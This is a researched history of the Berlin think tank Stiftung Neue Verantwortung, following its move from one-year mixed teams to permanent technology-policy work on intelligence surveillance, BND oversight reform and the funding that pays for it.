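# How Stiftung Neue Verantwortung became a technology-policy think tank

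## From a platform for young professionals to a digital programme, 2008 to 2014

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV, "New Responsibility Foundation") is a Berlin think tank that has been called interface since June 2024. It publishes analysis and proposals on technology policy, including government surveillance, cyber security, artificial intelligence and semiconductors. It began in 2008 as a programme in which young professionals from companies, public administration, universities and civil society spent about a year working together on a social question, and it did not yet specialise in technology policy.

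According to its own history, written in 2016 or later, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) originally aimed to make young professionals aware of pressing social problems and enable them to take responsibility for them. Its founding organisations included acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences; the Federation of German Industries (BDI); the Union of German Academies of Sciences and Humanities; the German Sports Confederation; and Egon Zehnder International, an executive recruitment firm. Much of the early money came from business. Donors included the entrepreneur Friedhelm Loh, the energy company EnBW, Bosch, the security-technology company Giesecke & Devrient, and Beisheim Holding, whose building on Potsdamer Platz housed SNV's offices.

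SNV also places its founding in the context of the economic crisis. The dates fit only loosely, since the founding was public by early July 2008, two months before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

Lars Zimmermann, Tobias Leipprand and Timo Noetzel ran the organisation in its first years. Although "Stiftung" means "foundation", SNV is a registered association (eingetragener Verein), a legal form that needs no capital and involves less cost and paperwork. SNV says it chose the word to stress that its work is non-profit. Because it has no endowment, it has to keep raising the money it spends, so what it can do depends partly on who is willing to give.

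### A year in a mixed team

SNV advertised projects and recruited a team for each. A fellow led the team of associates for a limited period, and at the end they presented their ideas in publications and at events. For example, SNV put out a call for associates for 2010–2011 for *Neue Vermögenskultur* ("a new culture of wealth"). The project was about what political and social conditions would lead rich citizens to put private wealth into social investments. SNV wanted philosophers, theologians, psychologists, economists, and lawyers who knew foundation law, and it wanted them from banks, family offices, federal and state ministries, parliamentary groups, charities, and newspapers. The call doesn't mention pay or hours, so it is hard to say how much of the working week associates spent on the project.

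One product of the model is *Zehn Thesen für eine politische „Partei mit Zukunft“* ("ten theses for a political party with a future", 2010), a policy brief on party reform by the fellow Knut Bergmann and nine associates of the 2009/2010 intake. It proposes trial memberships, a mentor for every new member, and changes to the law on parties so that people without a fixed local branch could send delegates to conferences. Much of it concerns the internet, including online votes and event calendars in formats that other websites could reuse. People at SNV were therefore writing about digital subjects before it had a digital programme, though here only as a means of reforming parties. A note in the brief says that it expresses its authors' personal views and not necessarily those of SNV.

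The teams therefore covered a wide range of subjects. SNV's list includes intelligent power grids, government foresight, urban industrial policy and European social policy. Other teams worked on social mobility and collaborative democracy.

A belief about leadership held this together more than any field of knowledge did. In an interview of about 2014 with a foundation that had supported his studies, Haniel Stiftung's *Ich habe großen Respekt vor Politikern* ("I have great respect for politicians"), Leipprand described a study, with Egon Zehnder as a partner, for which he and others had questioned 30 senior figures, among them federal ministers, company heads and constitutional judges. By his account, they agreed that Germany could manage problems such as the energy transition only through better cooperation between sectors, and that this required people who knew more than one sector from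 the inside. Leipprand thought such careers were still far too rare. On that view, a year in a mixed team makes sense, and the resulting paper matters less than the people who wrote it. WHU's *CEO at LEAD Academy*, a biography of Leipprand from a German business school, credits him with setting up a development programme for over 100 executives at SNV, which is consistent with this emphasis on people.

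The drawback for a think tank is that people leave. Maximilian Stern, an associate in the 2011/12 team on collaborative democracy, went on to run the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, according to the World Economic Forum's short alumni biography, *Maximilian Stern*. Sebastian Gallander, a fellow on social mobility in 2011 and 2012, had moved to the Vodafone foundation by the time of the interview in Speth and Zimmer (2015), *Pragmatische Lösungen für gesellschaftliche Probleme* ("pragmatic solutions for social problems"). Leipprand left in 2013 to head LEAD, an organisation that trains leaders. These moves succeed in building a network, since SNV then knows somebody in each of those places, but the people take their knowledge with them. A bill can take two or three years to get through a ministry and a parliament, and a team that disbands after one year will usually be gone when an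 official has a question about a later draft. No one at SNV seems to have measured this effect, but it follows from the design. The surveillance work described below shows what changes when the same people stay.

### Ben Scott and the European Digital Agenda

Digital policy came to SNV with Ben Scott, an American who was a visiting fellow there by 2012. He was also senior adviser to the Open Technology Institute, the internet-policy arm of the New America Foundation in Washington. *Ben Scott*, a speaker's biography from the German media-development network FoME, lists his earlier jobs. He had been policy adviser for innovation at the US State Department, in a small team that advised Hillary Clinton on technology and foreign policy. Before that, he led the Washington office of Free Press, a non-profit that campaigns on media and communications policy, for six years. Earlier still, he handled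 telecommunications law for Bernie Sanders in the House of Representatives.

Scott's background explains a lot about the programme that followed. He had worked on internet policy as a legislative aide, a campaigner and a government adviser, and he knew people in Washington from each of those roles. SNV made him director of a new programme, the European Digital Agenda, which was separate from the European Commission's similarly named policy. Stefan Heumann joined in 2013 and became his deputy. Heumann's later contributor biography on Lawfare, an American website about national-security law, credits him with helping to build up SNV's focus on technology and public policy. He probably wrote it himself, as contributors generally do, but his name on the programme's publications from 2013 onwards supports the account.

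The programme kept the founding idea of mixing sectors. In its description of itself, it promised neutral forums for government, business, academia and civil society. It also promised to work with government on policies from first concept to implementation, which the one-year teams could hardly have offered.

Its first big subject was the surveillance revealed in documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from the agency. Newspapers began to publish them in June 2013. The NSA does signals intelligence, which means it intercepts and analyses communications. The documents described Prism, a programme through which the NSA obtained user data from nine large American internet companies, and a court order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. They also showed that GCHQ, the NSA's British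 counterpart, had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables. German politicians protested loudly, but some documents concerned Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the BND. It used an NSA search system called XKeyscore and, as *Der Spiegel* reported, regularly sent the NSA huge amounts of metadata (data on who communicates with whom and when, without the content).

### The surveillance-law paper of September 2013

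In *Law and Policy in Internet Surveillance Programs*, Heumann and Scott (2013) set out to test whether Germany controlled its intelligence services more tightly than the United States did, as German critics of Washington assumed, mostly without saying so. SNV and the Open Technology Institute published the paper on 30 September, less than four months after the first disclosures. The paper compares the legal authorisation of surveillance, the scope and working of the programmes, and oversight in the United States, Britain and Germany. It concentrates on surveillance of foreigners because that was the subject of the dispute.

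They found broad wording everywhere in the rules on authorisation. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 at first allowed the agencies to target only foreign powers and their agents. After a 2008 amendment, the agencies could collect "foreign intelligence information", which includes anything related to the conduct of US foreign affairs. In Britain, a minister normally had to know the name of the person or company under surveillance before signing a warrant. But for communications with one end outside the country, a general certificate listing themes such as terrorism or the intentions of foreign governments was enough.

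Two German laws govern the BND's surveillance. The BND law of 1990 lets the service gather whatever matters to foreign and security policy. The stricter G-10 law applies where surveillance touches Article 10 of the constitution, which protects the privacy of post and telecommunications. Its permitted grounds for surveillance range from an imminent military attack to money laundering. The G-10 law had a weak point, because the government did not think Article 10 covered communications between foreigners abroad and so did not submit them to the body that enforces the law. Heumann and Scott took this from an article by Berthold Huber, a judge who sat on that body, and noted that legal scholars disputed the government's reading.

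Heumann and Scott argued that the legal protections for citizens' messages were circular. In their account, agencies intercept first because internet traffic mixes domestic and foreign messages, and filters cannot separate them reliably in real time. The agencies apply the legal restrictions only when somebody searches the stored data or passes it on. They are then supposed to delete what they find from their own citizens, unless it is relevant to foreign intelligence. But relevance was the reason for intercepting everything in the first place, so the agencies keep whatever is useful, even if legal rules were meant to protect it.

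This is a strong point against the American rules, which they described in detail, but their evidence does not fully support it for all three countries. They wrote that little was known about how GCHQ deleted data. The German rules they cited were tighter, banning the capture of the core of private life and requiring a review at least every six months and a written record of deletions.

Heumann and Scott did find that the three countries' surveillance differed in scope. The NSA's programmes were the largest, and many big internet companies are American and therefore subject to American court orders. Britain came close because so many Atlantic cables land there. Much less was known about the BND. According to media reports, it monitored international traffic at DE-CIX in Frankfurt, Germany's largest internet exchange point. The G-10 law limits such monitoring to 20 per cent of transmission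 capacity, which Heumann and Scott pointed out is a looser limit than the 20 per cent of traffic that journalists usually reported. Lines rarely run full, so a fifth of capacity can hold far more than a fifth of the messages. The best figures came from the German parliament's oversight reports. In 2010 the BND searched with more than 15,000 keywords and flagged over 37 million communications, of which it judged 213 relevant, or about one in 174,000. The BND blamed the high total on an unusual amount of spam. The next year the total fell to just under 3 million with only slightly fewer keywords, and Heumann and Scott thought the most likely reason was better filters.

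Cooperation between the agencies also matters, because if each may watch the other's citizens more freely than its own, both can get around their domestic limits by exchanging data. Heumann and Scott showed that this opportunity existed, but not how often the agencies used it.

The German assumption is hardest to defend without qualification when it comes to oversight. Only the United States involved judges in authorising some of the programmes. The court that does this has eleven federal judges, who meet in secret, hear only the government's side and rarely refuse. In Germany, surveillance is approved by the G-10 Commission, whose four members and four deputies are appointed by a parliamentary committee. The commission is not a court, but its mandate is wider than the American court's because it also checks how the services carry out the surveillance it has approved and investigates complaints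 from citizens. Britain had the weakest arrangement, with ministers signing the warrants and a commissioner reviewing a small share of them afterwards. As far as the authors could tell, oversight had not significantly hindered the programmes' growth in any of the three countries.

Heumann and Scott concluded that American policy was not fundamentally different from that of its two allies, and that reform in Washington alone would therefore not be enough. Their comparison of statutes holds up well. Their comparison of practice is weaker because it rests on leaks and press reports, which were plentiful for the NSA and scarce for the BND, and they admitted that they lacked the facts for a like-for-like comparison. A suspicious reader could also suspect bias, since one of them was a former State Department adviser telling Germans, in a joint publication with a Washington institute, that their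 laws were no better than America's. But the two also called the worries about the NSA warranted and a reform debate in Washington necessary. A critic who objected to the scale of American surveillance could accept the entire legal comparison and remain just as angry.

### From comparison to proposals

Scott returned to the subject in *Modernizing Privacy and Security Policy in Germany* (Scott, 2014), a speech he gave on 3 December 2014 at a conference on privacy and data protection. He began by predicting that the Snowden affair would lead to nothing. A modest reform bill had just failed in the US Senate, and no European government had seriously tried to deal with its own part in the NSA's work.

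Scott thought the damage would show up slowly, as a kind of resignation, and cited an American poll as evidence. Only 5 per cent of respondents had not heard of the surveillance programmes, 91 per cent agreed that they had lost control over how personal information is collected, and 80 per cent agreed that people should be concerned about government monitoring. Scott concluded that most people knew, cared, and saw nothing they could do. The first two claims are fair readings of the numbers, but the third is a guess, because none of the answers he quoted concerned what people believed they could do, and many people tell pollsters that something worries them without minding it much in daily life.

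Scott's speech centred on legitimacy, which he defined as "control over the application of power according to norms and social values". He argued that most people want assurance that surveillance has enforced limits, not an end to all surveillance. Americans and Germans draw those limits differently for historical reasons. Many Americans take pride in the power of their agencies, while Germans, after the twentieth century, take pride in restraining such power. Scott therefore advised Germany to use its unusual credibility on the control of state power to persuade other countries, but only after reforming its own law, since it could not ask them for changes it had not made itself. He saw little value in threats of retaliation or in the "no-spy agreement" that German politicians had been demanding.

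Scott announced four proposals and then gave five:

- more technical staff and better access for the parliamentary oversight committee and the G-10 Commission;
- an agreement under which American companies could refuse a US request for German data unless the German government had authorised it;
- a legal framework against industrial espionage, with independent oversight and heavy penalties;
- German leadership on encryption standards and on security certificates for hardware and software;
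- published criteria for the surveillance of non-citizens, with regular figures on the number and purpose of requests.

Several of these reappear in the German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Digital Dialogue* (2015). It is the report of a working group that SNV and the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation for transatlantic relations, convened with a grant from the German Foreign Office. Seven of the outside members came from the German side and six from the American. SAP, Hewlett-Packard Germany, Microsoft, Cisco and the German internet industry association eco each sent someone. Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy & Technology represented civil society, and most of the others came from research institutes and universities. No member represented a government or an intelligence service. The group met in a series of sessions, and staff of the host institutions wrote up the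 results, with Scott as rapporteur.

In the report, each country has something to offer that the other lacks. The Americans had moved first on oversight. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 gave the surveillance court a panel of outside experts and required the government to declassify opinions that interpret the law in new ways. The group recommended that both countries go further, with independent counsel to argue against the government in authorisation hearings, judicial or quasi-judicial review of every surveillance request, and a ban on accepting raw intelligence from a partner if it would have been illegal to gather at home. The group also recommended that foreigners ideally have the same protection as citizens.

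The group saw more to learn from Europe on police access to data stored abroad, because law-enforcement agencies there already coordinated such requests fairly well. It wanted governments to settle which country's law applies, so that companies would no longer have to choose which law to break, and to modernise or replace the slow treaties on legal assistance. This became urgent in October 2015, when the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement under which companies moved personal data to the United States. The group took the German government as the model on encryption, because Germany supported strong encryption without back doors for the police. It asked both governments to support such encryption and to stop hoarding undisclosed software flaws.

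Getting Microsoft and Human Rights Watch into one report required compromises. Taking part did not commit a member to any particular proposal, so the "broad support" that the rapporteurs describe is support for a general direction. The section on access to data leaves out intelligence agencies, the original cause of the dispute, on the grounds that governments were unlikely to agree about them soon. It recommends clear rules and secure products that customers abroad will trust, which a technology company would also want for commercial reasons. The recommendations may still be right, but the companies' agreement is weaker evidence for them than it looks.

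The assessment of Germany had also become more critical. In 2013 Heumann and Scott had found more similarities than differences between Germany and the United States. The 2015 report describes American oversight law as more comprehensive than German law, despite its modest effect. In between, a Bundestag committee of inquiry into the NSA had found little new about the NSA but a great deal about the BND's cooperation with it. These findings support the doubts of 2013 fairly well.

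Much of the later think tank's approach is already visible in this work. Heumann and Scott turned a political quarrel into questions about statutes and institutions. They compared countries, began with the faults of German law, and ended with proposals specific enough for a ministry or a parliamentary group to use. They inherited the mixed working group from the fellows and associates, though its members were now more senior. Unlike earlier teams, Heumann and Scott also stayed for years. A team on the old model would have formed and dispersed about twice between September 2013 and November 2015, but the two of them were still there when the governing coalition began to negotiate a reform of BND oversight.

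The report of November 2015 lists both in new positions, Scott as managing director of SNV and Heumann as director of the European Digital Agenda. SNV still named energy and the future of government as themes alongside digitalisation. SNV was renamed Interface in 2024, and its notice of the change dates its work on building an independent think tank from 2014. According to SNV's earlier account, the executive committee approved the new purpose in 2015.

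## The decision, the people and the money, 2014 to 2021

The three founding leaders had left SNV's daily business by 2014, and the management board (one or more people who run SNV day to day) changed at the end of that year. According to press reports, Anna Wohlfarth, who had sat on the board since 2012, took over as sole head. In 2015 the management board proposed turning SNV into an expert organisation on the political and social questions of technological change, and the executive committee, the body above it, agreed. Heumann ran the European Digital Agenda until March 2016 and then joined the management board.

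In announcing its new name, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) dates the work of building a think tank from 2014, whereas interface's *About us*, written after the renaming, dates the focus on technology from 2015. Both dates can be right, because the new management board came in at the very end of 2014 and had to write a proposal before anyone could approve it. The European Digital Agenda was also already publishing the kind of work that the proposal would extend to the whole organisation.

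In its German announcement, interface claimed to have been publishing as an independent think tank since 2014, which is harder to accept. The claim is fair for Heumann and Scott's programme, but SNV as a whole still had other themes in late 2015. Counting from 2014 also gave the announcement a round ten years to look back on. It is probably best to say that SNV's people changed in 2014 and its purpose in 2015.

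The association remained the same legal entity throughout. According to interface's current list, its members still include Acatech, the Union of German Academies, Egon Zehnder and the German Olympic Sports Confederation. The Federation of German Industries is the only founding organisation missing from the list.

### Why technology

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung said it chose technology policy because Germany had many excellent institutes and think tanks for foreign, economic and environmental policy, but no comparable expert organisation for new technologies that dealt with current politics. German universities could have had many people studying the internet without filling this gap, if few of them worked on the questions that ministries and parliament faced at the time.

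The management board also chose technology partly because, as SNV wrote in its FAQ, its method had been particularly successful on technological change. SNV did not support the first reason with a survey of existing institutes or this one with a measure of success, and it was asking donors to pay for filling the gap it described. Still, the speed and detail of the 2013 paper on surveillance law make the account believable.

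### Who gets the credit

Wohlfarth has the clearest claim to having led the reorganisation. She had worked for the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce in Brussels, the Federal Agency for Civic Education and the Bertelsmann Foundation. In its biography of her, interface states that she "was in charge of its reorganization" into a think tank. Because she heads interface, this is close to her own account, but the dates support it. She joined the management board two years before the change, and around 2024 SNV listed her as the board's only member.

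Heumann's claim to credit concerns the content of the work. According to Startupnight's *Dr. Stefan Heumann*, a speaker's biography for a 2018 event in Berlin, he "initiated and built" the European Digital Agenda with Scott and so laid the foundation for the later think tank. His biography for the World Policy Conference says only that he "helped establish" the programme, but adds that he shaped SNV's development. "Helped establish" fits better with his start as Scott's deputy.

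Scott's biographies give him increasingly senior roles at SNV. An early one at Stanford's cyberlaw centre lists him as a visiting fellow, and the one at New America lists him as director of the European Digital Agenda. He "co-led" SNV according to The Progressive Post, a European political magazine, and "led" it according to Aspen Digital, an American programme on technology and society. "Co-led" has the best support, because *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (Scott, Heumann and Lorenz, 2018) lists both Scott and Heumann as members of the management board, and Wohlfarth was also on the board.

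The dates of Scott's service on the board are less certain. He may have joined the leadership as early as 2014, was managing director by November 2015, and was still a board member on 15 January 2018, when that paper appeared. No dated document shows when he left. In 2016 he also coordinated the technology-policy advisers of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, so he is unlikely to have worked only for SNV that year.

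The fourth person on the list is Sebastian Rieger, the communications director. According to interface's *Sebastian Rieger*, he has been developing the organisation into a leading technology think tank since 2014, and he built the team that gets its research to the press and policymakers. The claims about these four people mostly fit together, because running an organisation, writing its best-known papers and getting people to read them are different jobs. But nearly all the claims come from the people concerned or their employers, and such biographies rarely mention what a colleague did.

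### Permanent specialists and a working method

The biggest practical change was that SNV began to employ experts and keep them, so that, unlike the early fellows, they could follow one subject for years. It had 17 staff, 14 of whom worked on content, when it wrote its FAQ. The FAQ includes the 2016 budget, so it dates from 2016 or later.

SNV calls its way of working "collaborative problem solving". Staff begin with a research sprint, in which they quickly analyse a problem and sketch possible solutions, whereas a conventional institute might first write a long study. They then take the sketches to experts in government, companies, universities and civil society to find the bad ideas early, a step SNV calls "radical testing". Staff drop or revise whatever fails and test again until they have a proposal concrete enough to publish.

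Testing a paper early lets officials change it while it is still a sketch. Once the study is finished, they can only accept it or object, and its author has spent months becoming attached to it. The method also keeps the founding idea of mixing sectors. In the early years outsiders made up the team and wrote the paper, but under this method they criticise drafts for which SNV's staff are responsible. interface still works in much the same way and says it picks outside experts for skill and independent thinking, ahead of seniority or academic rank.

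SNV also wrote that the resulting proposals receive broad support, which is more doubtful. Testing shows whether a proposal survives the objections of the people SNV invited, so the result depends heavily on whom it invites. If a software company tells SNV that a planned security rule is unworkable, the company may be right, since it knows its products better than anyone in Berlin does, or it may simply not want the expense. Somebody at SNV has to know enough to tell the difference, which is perhaps the best argument for permanent specialists. Repeated rounds of comment may also favour proposals that annoy nobody, though a think tank can resist this if it is willing to publish a proposal that some of its testers dislike.

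Specialists are expensive, and SNV spent most of its money on staff. According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung* (2024), its profit and loss account for 2023, staff cost €1.89 million out of total spending of about €2.51 million, or 75 per cent. The share was 78 per cent in 2022. SNV ended 2023 with a surplus of €11,470, equal to less than two days' spending.

This creates a difficulty that the one-year teams did not have. SNV needs its experts to stay, but it raises most of its money for particular projects, most of which, by its own account, run for one to three years. For example, the *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung* entry in the Hewlett Foundation's list of grants records $50,000 for twelve months of research on misinformation from April 2018. To keep an expert for five years, SNV therefore has to win several grants in a row or find institutional funding, which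 the organisation can spend as it chooses.

### Where the money came from

SNV's income roughly doubled between 2016 and 2021. SNV reported a budget of about €1.2 million for 2016, with 70 per cent from eight foundations, 20 per cent from 14 companies and 10 per cent from public institutions and universities. The later figures come from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Financial Transparency (2019)* (2021) and its reports for 2020 and 2021, which list every donor.

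| Year | Total | Foundations and other non-profits | Public bodies and universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about €1,200,000 | about €840,000 | about €120,000 | about €240,000 |
| 2019 | €1,615,000 | €1,108,000 | €308,000 | €200,000 |
| 2020 | €2,141,000 | €1,360,000 | €689,000 | €50,000 |
| 2021 | €2,463,000 | €1,384,000 | €830,000 | €249,000 |

The 2016 amounts are calculated from rounded percentages. For the other years, the split between foundations and public bodies comes from adding up SNV's donor lists. The 2020 total also includes about €42,000 in fees, refunds and similar income.

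Company funding barely changed between 2016 and 2021, apart from a dip in 2020, when the chemicals maker LANXESS was the only company to give cash. The budget still grew by more than €500,000 that year. From 2016 to 2021 it rose by about €1.26 million, of which public bodies supplied roughly €710,000, foundations roughly €540,000 and companies perhaps €10,000.

Public bodies provided about 19 per cent of SNV's budget in 2019 and about 34 per cent in 2021. This growth is easy to miss because SNV usually reported foundations and public bodies as one figure. In 2019 the public money came mostly from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the Foreign Office and the European Commission. By 2021 Swedish, Finnish and Dutch government bodies had also become donors. The largest public donor was the Foreign Office, with €219,247, or 9 per cent.

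Government funding could be awkward for a think tank that judges government policy. Even if a ministry demands nothing, the people it funds may soften their judgments with the next application in mind. The danger seems limited here, since the list of funders has 17 separate entries, including several governments and a research funder. But the small share of company money does not mean that SNV had no donors with a stake in its conclusions.

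### How well the independence rules work

SNV's rules forbid donors to choose its topics or decide how its experts work, what they propose or which positions they take in public. As a rule, no company may give more than 5 per cent of the budget, and companies may support only the organisation as a whole, not a particular topic or project. SNV links these rules to its staff's need for help from experts on all sides, which it expects to get only as long as no single point of view dominates.

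In the years with full donor lists, no company gave SNV more cash than the 5 per cent cap allowed. The largest company donor of 2019 gave €50,000, or 3 per cent, and the largest of 2021, the security-software company Avast, gave €83,014, also 3 per cent. SNV also had free offices on Potsdamer Platz, which Immago AG provided until September 2021. SNV recorded their use without giving it a value, so there is no way to tell whether they were worth more than the cap, which was about €81,000 in 2019.

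The cap applies only to companies, so it also leaves out the largest donors. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, gave €317,873 in 2019, which SNV put at 19 per cent of its budget. Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and the Hewlett Foundation together provided about 44 per cent. In 2021 the Open Society Foundations were the largest donor, with 16 per cent.

Treating foundations differently is defensible, because a company may gain or lose money directly from a law on which SNV advises, while a foundation usually has no product to protect. But foundations have political aims of their own, and losing one that supplies a fifth of the budget can do more damage than losing any company under the cap. SNV's promise that donors do not choose its topics also needs some qualification, because it described asking foundations and public bodies for the resources to investigate a specific topic.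 The idea may well come from SNV's staff, but the funders decide whether there is money to pursue it.

The line between companies and foundations is also not very sharp. In the answers that cover 2016, SNV named the chemicals company Evonik among its business donors. In 2019 it listed the Evonik Foundation among its non-profit donors, with a contribution of €25,000. The foundation named after the software company Datev gave €92,500 in 2021, partly for work on the data economy. Under SNV's rules, Datev itself could not have funded work on that subject.

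SNV's 2021 accounts do not match its ban on company funding for particular topics. On the same page as the ban, SNV listed Avast's €83,014 under digital fundamental rights and €10,000 from HiSolutions, a security consultancy, under international cybersecurity policy. These two gifts made up 37 per cent of the year's company funding. Another €5,000 for cybersecurity policy came from nexus, a research institute that SNV labelled a corporation but listed in the table of public and non-profit donors.

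One innocent explanation is that SNV may have received unrestricted gifts and then chosen to spend them on those subjects, since the column is headed "Allocation of Funds". But the entry for the other paying companies in the table is "institutional funding" or its German equivalent, which suggests that whoever filled it in was drawing a distinction. The accounts don't show which reading is right. The sums are modest, at under 4 per cent of the budget, but the rule exists to prevent this kind of gift, and a short note would have cleared up the question. Under a stricter rule, interface now refuses money from companies directly affected by the policies it addresses.

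Even when SNV follows the ban, companies provide the money it can use most freely, because they can give only institutional funding. In 2019 they gave 12 per cent of the budget but more than two-thirds of the money listed purely as institutional, €199,750 out of €291,250. That total excludes Luminate, whose support was partly institutional and partly for projects. If SNV wanted to start work on a subject no foundation would yet pay for, company donations were among the few funds available. That changed in 2020, when the Robert Bosch Stiftung and Omidyar Network together gave almost €400,000 in institutional funding.

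### Scott and the Omidyar money

Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment firm of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. One of its initiatives became Luminate, part of The Omidyar Group, in October 2018, according to OCCRP (2018), an organisation of investigative journalists that received money from Luminate. Scott went to work for the same group at about that time. On 25 September 2018 he gave evidence to the Canadian parliament's Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, at a hearing on the breach of personal information involving Cambridge Analytica and Facebook (*Evidence*, 2018). The transcript at openparliament.ca (2018) lists him as director of policy and advocacy at Omidyar Network, a title he later held at Luminate.

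Scott had therefore taken the post within about eight months of the paper that names him as a member of SNV's management board. He may have held both positions for a while, since the date he left the board is unknown.

SNV received the €317,873 from Luminate the following year. In 2020 it received €378,878 from Luminate and €273,473 from Omidyar Network, together about 30 per cent of its budget, and in 2021 it received €305,655 from Luminate. The total over the three years was €1.28 million, about a fifth of SNV's income. The year the funding began is uncertain. Luminate lists a general grant to SNV for bringing technology companies, government and civil society together on policy proposals, but the entry has no date or amount.

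A former leader of SNV held a senior post at a major donor, and large payments followed his arrival. He may have recommended SNV or stayed out of the decision, and the dates are equally compatible with both. No document shows which he did, or whether the funding began before he moved. SNV was also a plausible recipient without him. The same Omidyar initiative gave $749,500 to another German non-profit, the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV (2018), in October 2018, and SNV worked on data and digital rights, one of Luminate's four areas.

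The connection continued after he left the management board. interface lists Scott on its advisory board as "Ben Scott (PhD), Luminate", although he has since become head of Reset, an organisation that campaigns for technology companies to serve the public good.

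## The new project areas, 2015 to 2022

The oldest of SNV's project areas was already running when the executive committee approved the new purpose in 2015. Throughout 2014 a team called the Privacy Project had discussed the loss of trust after the Snowden disclosures with academics, IT experts, officials, companies, civil-rights advocates, members of parliament and people from the intelligence services. It set out its proposals in *Eine Reformagenda für die deutschen Geheimdienste* ("a reform agenda for the German secret services"). One complaint was that the Bundestag's oversight committee had no legal power to investigate the services without going through their directors or the Chancellery. The brief followed on from the 2013 comparison of surveillance laws, so this area grew out of the European Digital Agenda.

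The same programme included a project on how governments can collect, use and publish data responsibly. Julia Manske, who had come from Vodafone, worked on it, according to *Julia Manske*, her speaker biography for the Berlin internet conference re:publica. Most of the other areas came later and owed more to an election, a partner or a new funder.

### Intelligence oversight and the BND reforms

Thorsten Wetzling led the work on intelligence. *The key to intelligence reform in Germany* (Wetzling 2016) discussed a legal gap that Heumann and Scott had noted in 2013. The G-10 Commission had no say over the interception of messages that begin and end outside Germany. The BND often intercepts these messages as they pass through German cables. By one estimate, they made up 90 per cent of its strategic surveillance, which is bulk interception without suspicion of a particular person.

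The commission was also badly equipped for the work within its remit. Its four members served part-time, travelled to Berlin once a month and first saw the government's surveillance orders on the day of the meeting. One of them, Frank Hofmann, had complained that the BND obtained the commission's approval for surveillance in Frankfurt and then used it to tap foreign traffic on a massive scale.

Wetzling wanted surveillance of foreigners abroad to require the commission's approval as well. He wanted the commission to have paid members, a secretariat of specialists and the right to check the BND's search terms. Like the Transatlantic Digital Dialogue, he also proposed that someone argue against the government before the commission decided, a role he called the civil-liberties advocate.

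Hofmann and the commission's vice-chairman, Bertold Huber, commented on the paper. SNV's testing method was especially useful here because few outsiders knew how the commission worked. But it also meant that two members of the commission had advised on a paper that recommended giving it more power and money. Not all the ideas were SNV's own. The Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, had asked for several of the same changes in June 2015, and Wetzling quoted their paper at length.

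The government wrote its bill in private and presented it just before the summer recess of 2016. Wetzling replied on 5 July with a short list of corrections, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *BND-Gesetzentwurf*. He welcomed the attempt to give foreign surveillance a legal basis, but asked for the advocate again, for real-time access to the BND's computer systems, and for overseers chosen by parliament. In September he and Gerhard Schindler, a former president of the BND, were among the seven experts at a public hearing, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 89. Sitzung* (2016).

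The Bundestag passed the bill in October without significant changes. Wetzling, whose job was to influence lawmakers, wrote in *Germany's intelligence reform* (2017) that the experts' recommendations had virtually no effect on the majority of them.

The law created an Independent Committee of two federal judges and a federal prosecutor, all appointed by the government. Surveillance of foreigners abroad required the committee's advance approval, which Wetzling considered real progress because American law required no such approval for foreigners' data. But the committee would usually decide without seeing the search terms, and the law did not specify its investigative powers. The law also sorted people and institutions into four groups with different levels of protection: Germans and people in Germany, EU and member-state institutions, other EU citizens, and the rest of the world. Wetzling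 doubted that the BND's filters could reliably separate these groups.

All of this rested on the government's view that Article 10 of the constitution did not protect foreigners abroad. Wetzling warned that if the Federal Constitutional Court disagreed, parliament would have to revise almost the entire reform. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, was already preparing a case.

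The court disagreed in its judgment of 19 May 2020. *BND-Reform, die Zweite* (Wetzling and Moßbrucker, 2020) summarises the ruling: Article 10 protects foreigners as well as Germans, and the 2016 rules violated the constitution. The court demanded clearer thresholds for surveillance and fully independent oversight of every step from collecting data to passing it on. Parliament had until the end of 2021 to comply.

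The hearing before the judgment had shown how limited the Independent Committee's access was. One of its judges testified that the committee had not been able to inspect any memorandum of understanding between the BND and a foreign partner service. To contact the G-10 Commission, committee members had to send a letter through the Chancellery, which was part of the government they were supposed to check.

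The ruling proved Wetzling right about the risk. Three leading constitutional lawyers had made the legal argument publicly in 2014, and Wetzling had never presented it as his own.

Wetzling and Daniel Moßbrucker now proposed a single court-like council for all three federal intelligence services. In 2016 Wetzling had wanted to strengthen the G-10 Commission. He now wanted to abolish it together with the Independent Committee, but both times he wanted to bring all strategic surveillance under one body. The federal data protection commissioner would check how the services handled data, and advocates would argue against the ministries. The German Research Foundation funded the study.

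The government's bill also proposed a new council, but a narrower one. A court-like arm would approve surveillance, and an administrative arm would check how the BND carried it out. The table compares what Wetzling had asked for, the 2016 law and the bill as it stood in February 2021.

| Proposal | Law of 2016 | Bill of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval of surveillance of foreigners abroad | Yes, by the Independent Committee | Yes, by the court-like arm of the new council |
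| One body for all strategic surveillance | No, a second body beside the G-10 Commission | No, the G-10 Commission stays |
| Parliament chooses the overseers | No, the government appoints them | Yes, the oversight committee elects them from official nominations |
| Overseers see the search terms | Orders must list them only for EU and member-state institutions | The administrative arm may check them, but the court-like arm does not see them before approving an order |
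| Advocate for people under surveillance | No | No |

SNV's objections had become much more technical by then. One concerned "suitability tests", in which the BND collects data without search terms to see whether a network is worth monitoring. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2020) had criticised these tests in its comments on the draft, and Wetzling (2021) objected in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* that the bill still set no limit on their duration or volume.

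He also wanted inspectors to have full access to the BND's log files, the automatic records of what staff do with data. Inspectors could then spot irregular deletions or receive an alert when the BND shared sensitive data. The bill mentioned these logs only for the BND's internal checks.

The government argued that search terms changed too often for the council to examine each one in advance. Wetzling replied that this assumed manual checks, whereas the court had invited the overseers to develop their own software. His answer seems fair, at least for routine checks, although software cannot easily judge whether a new target is justified.

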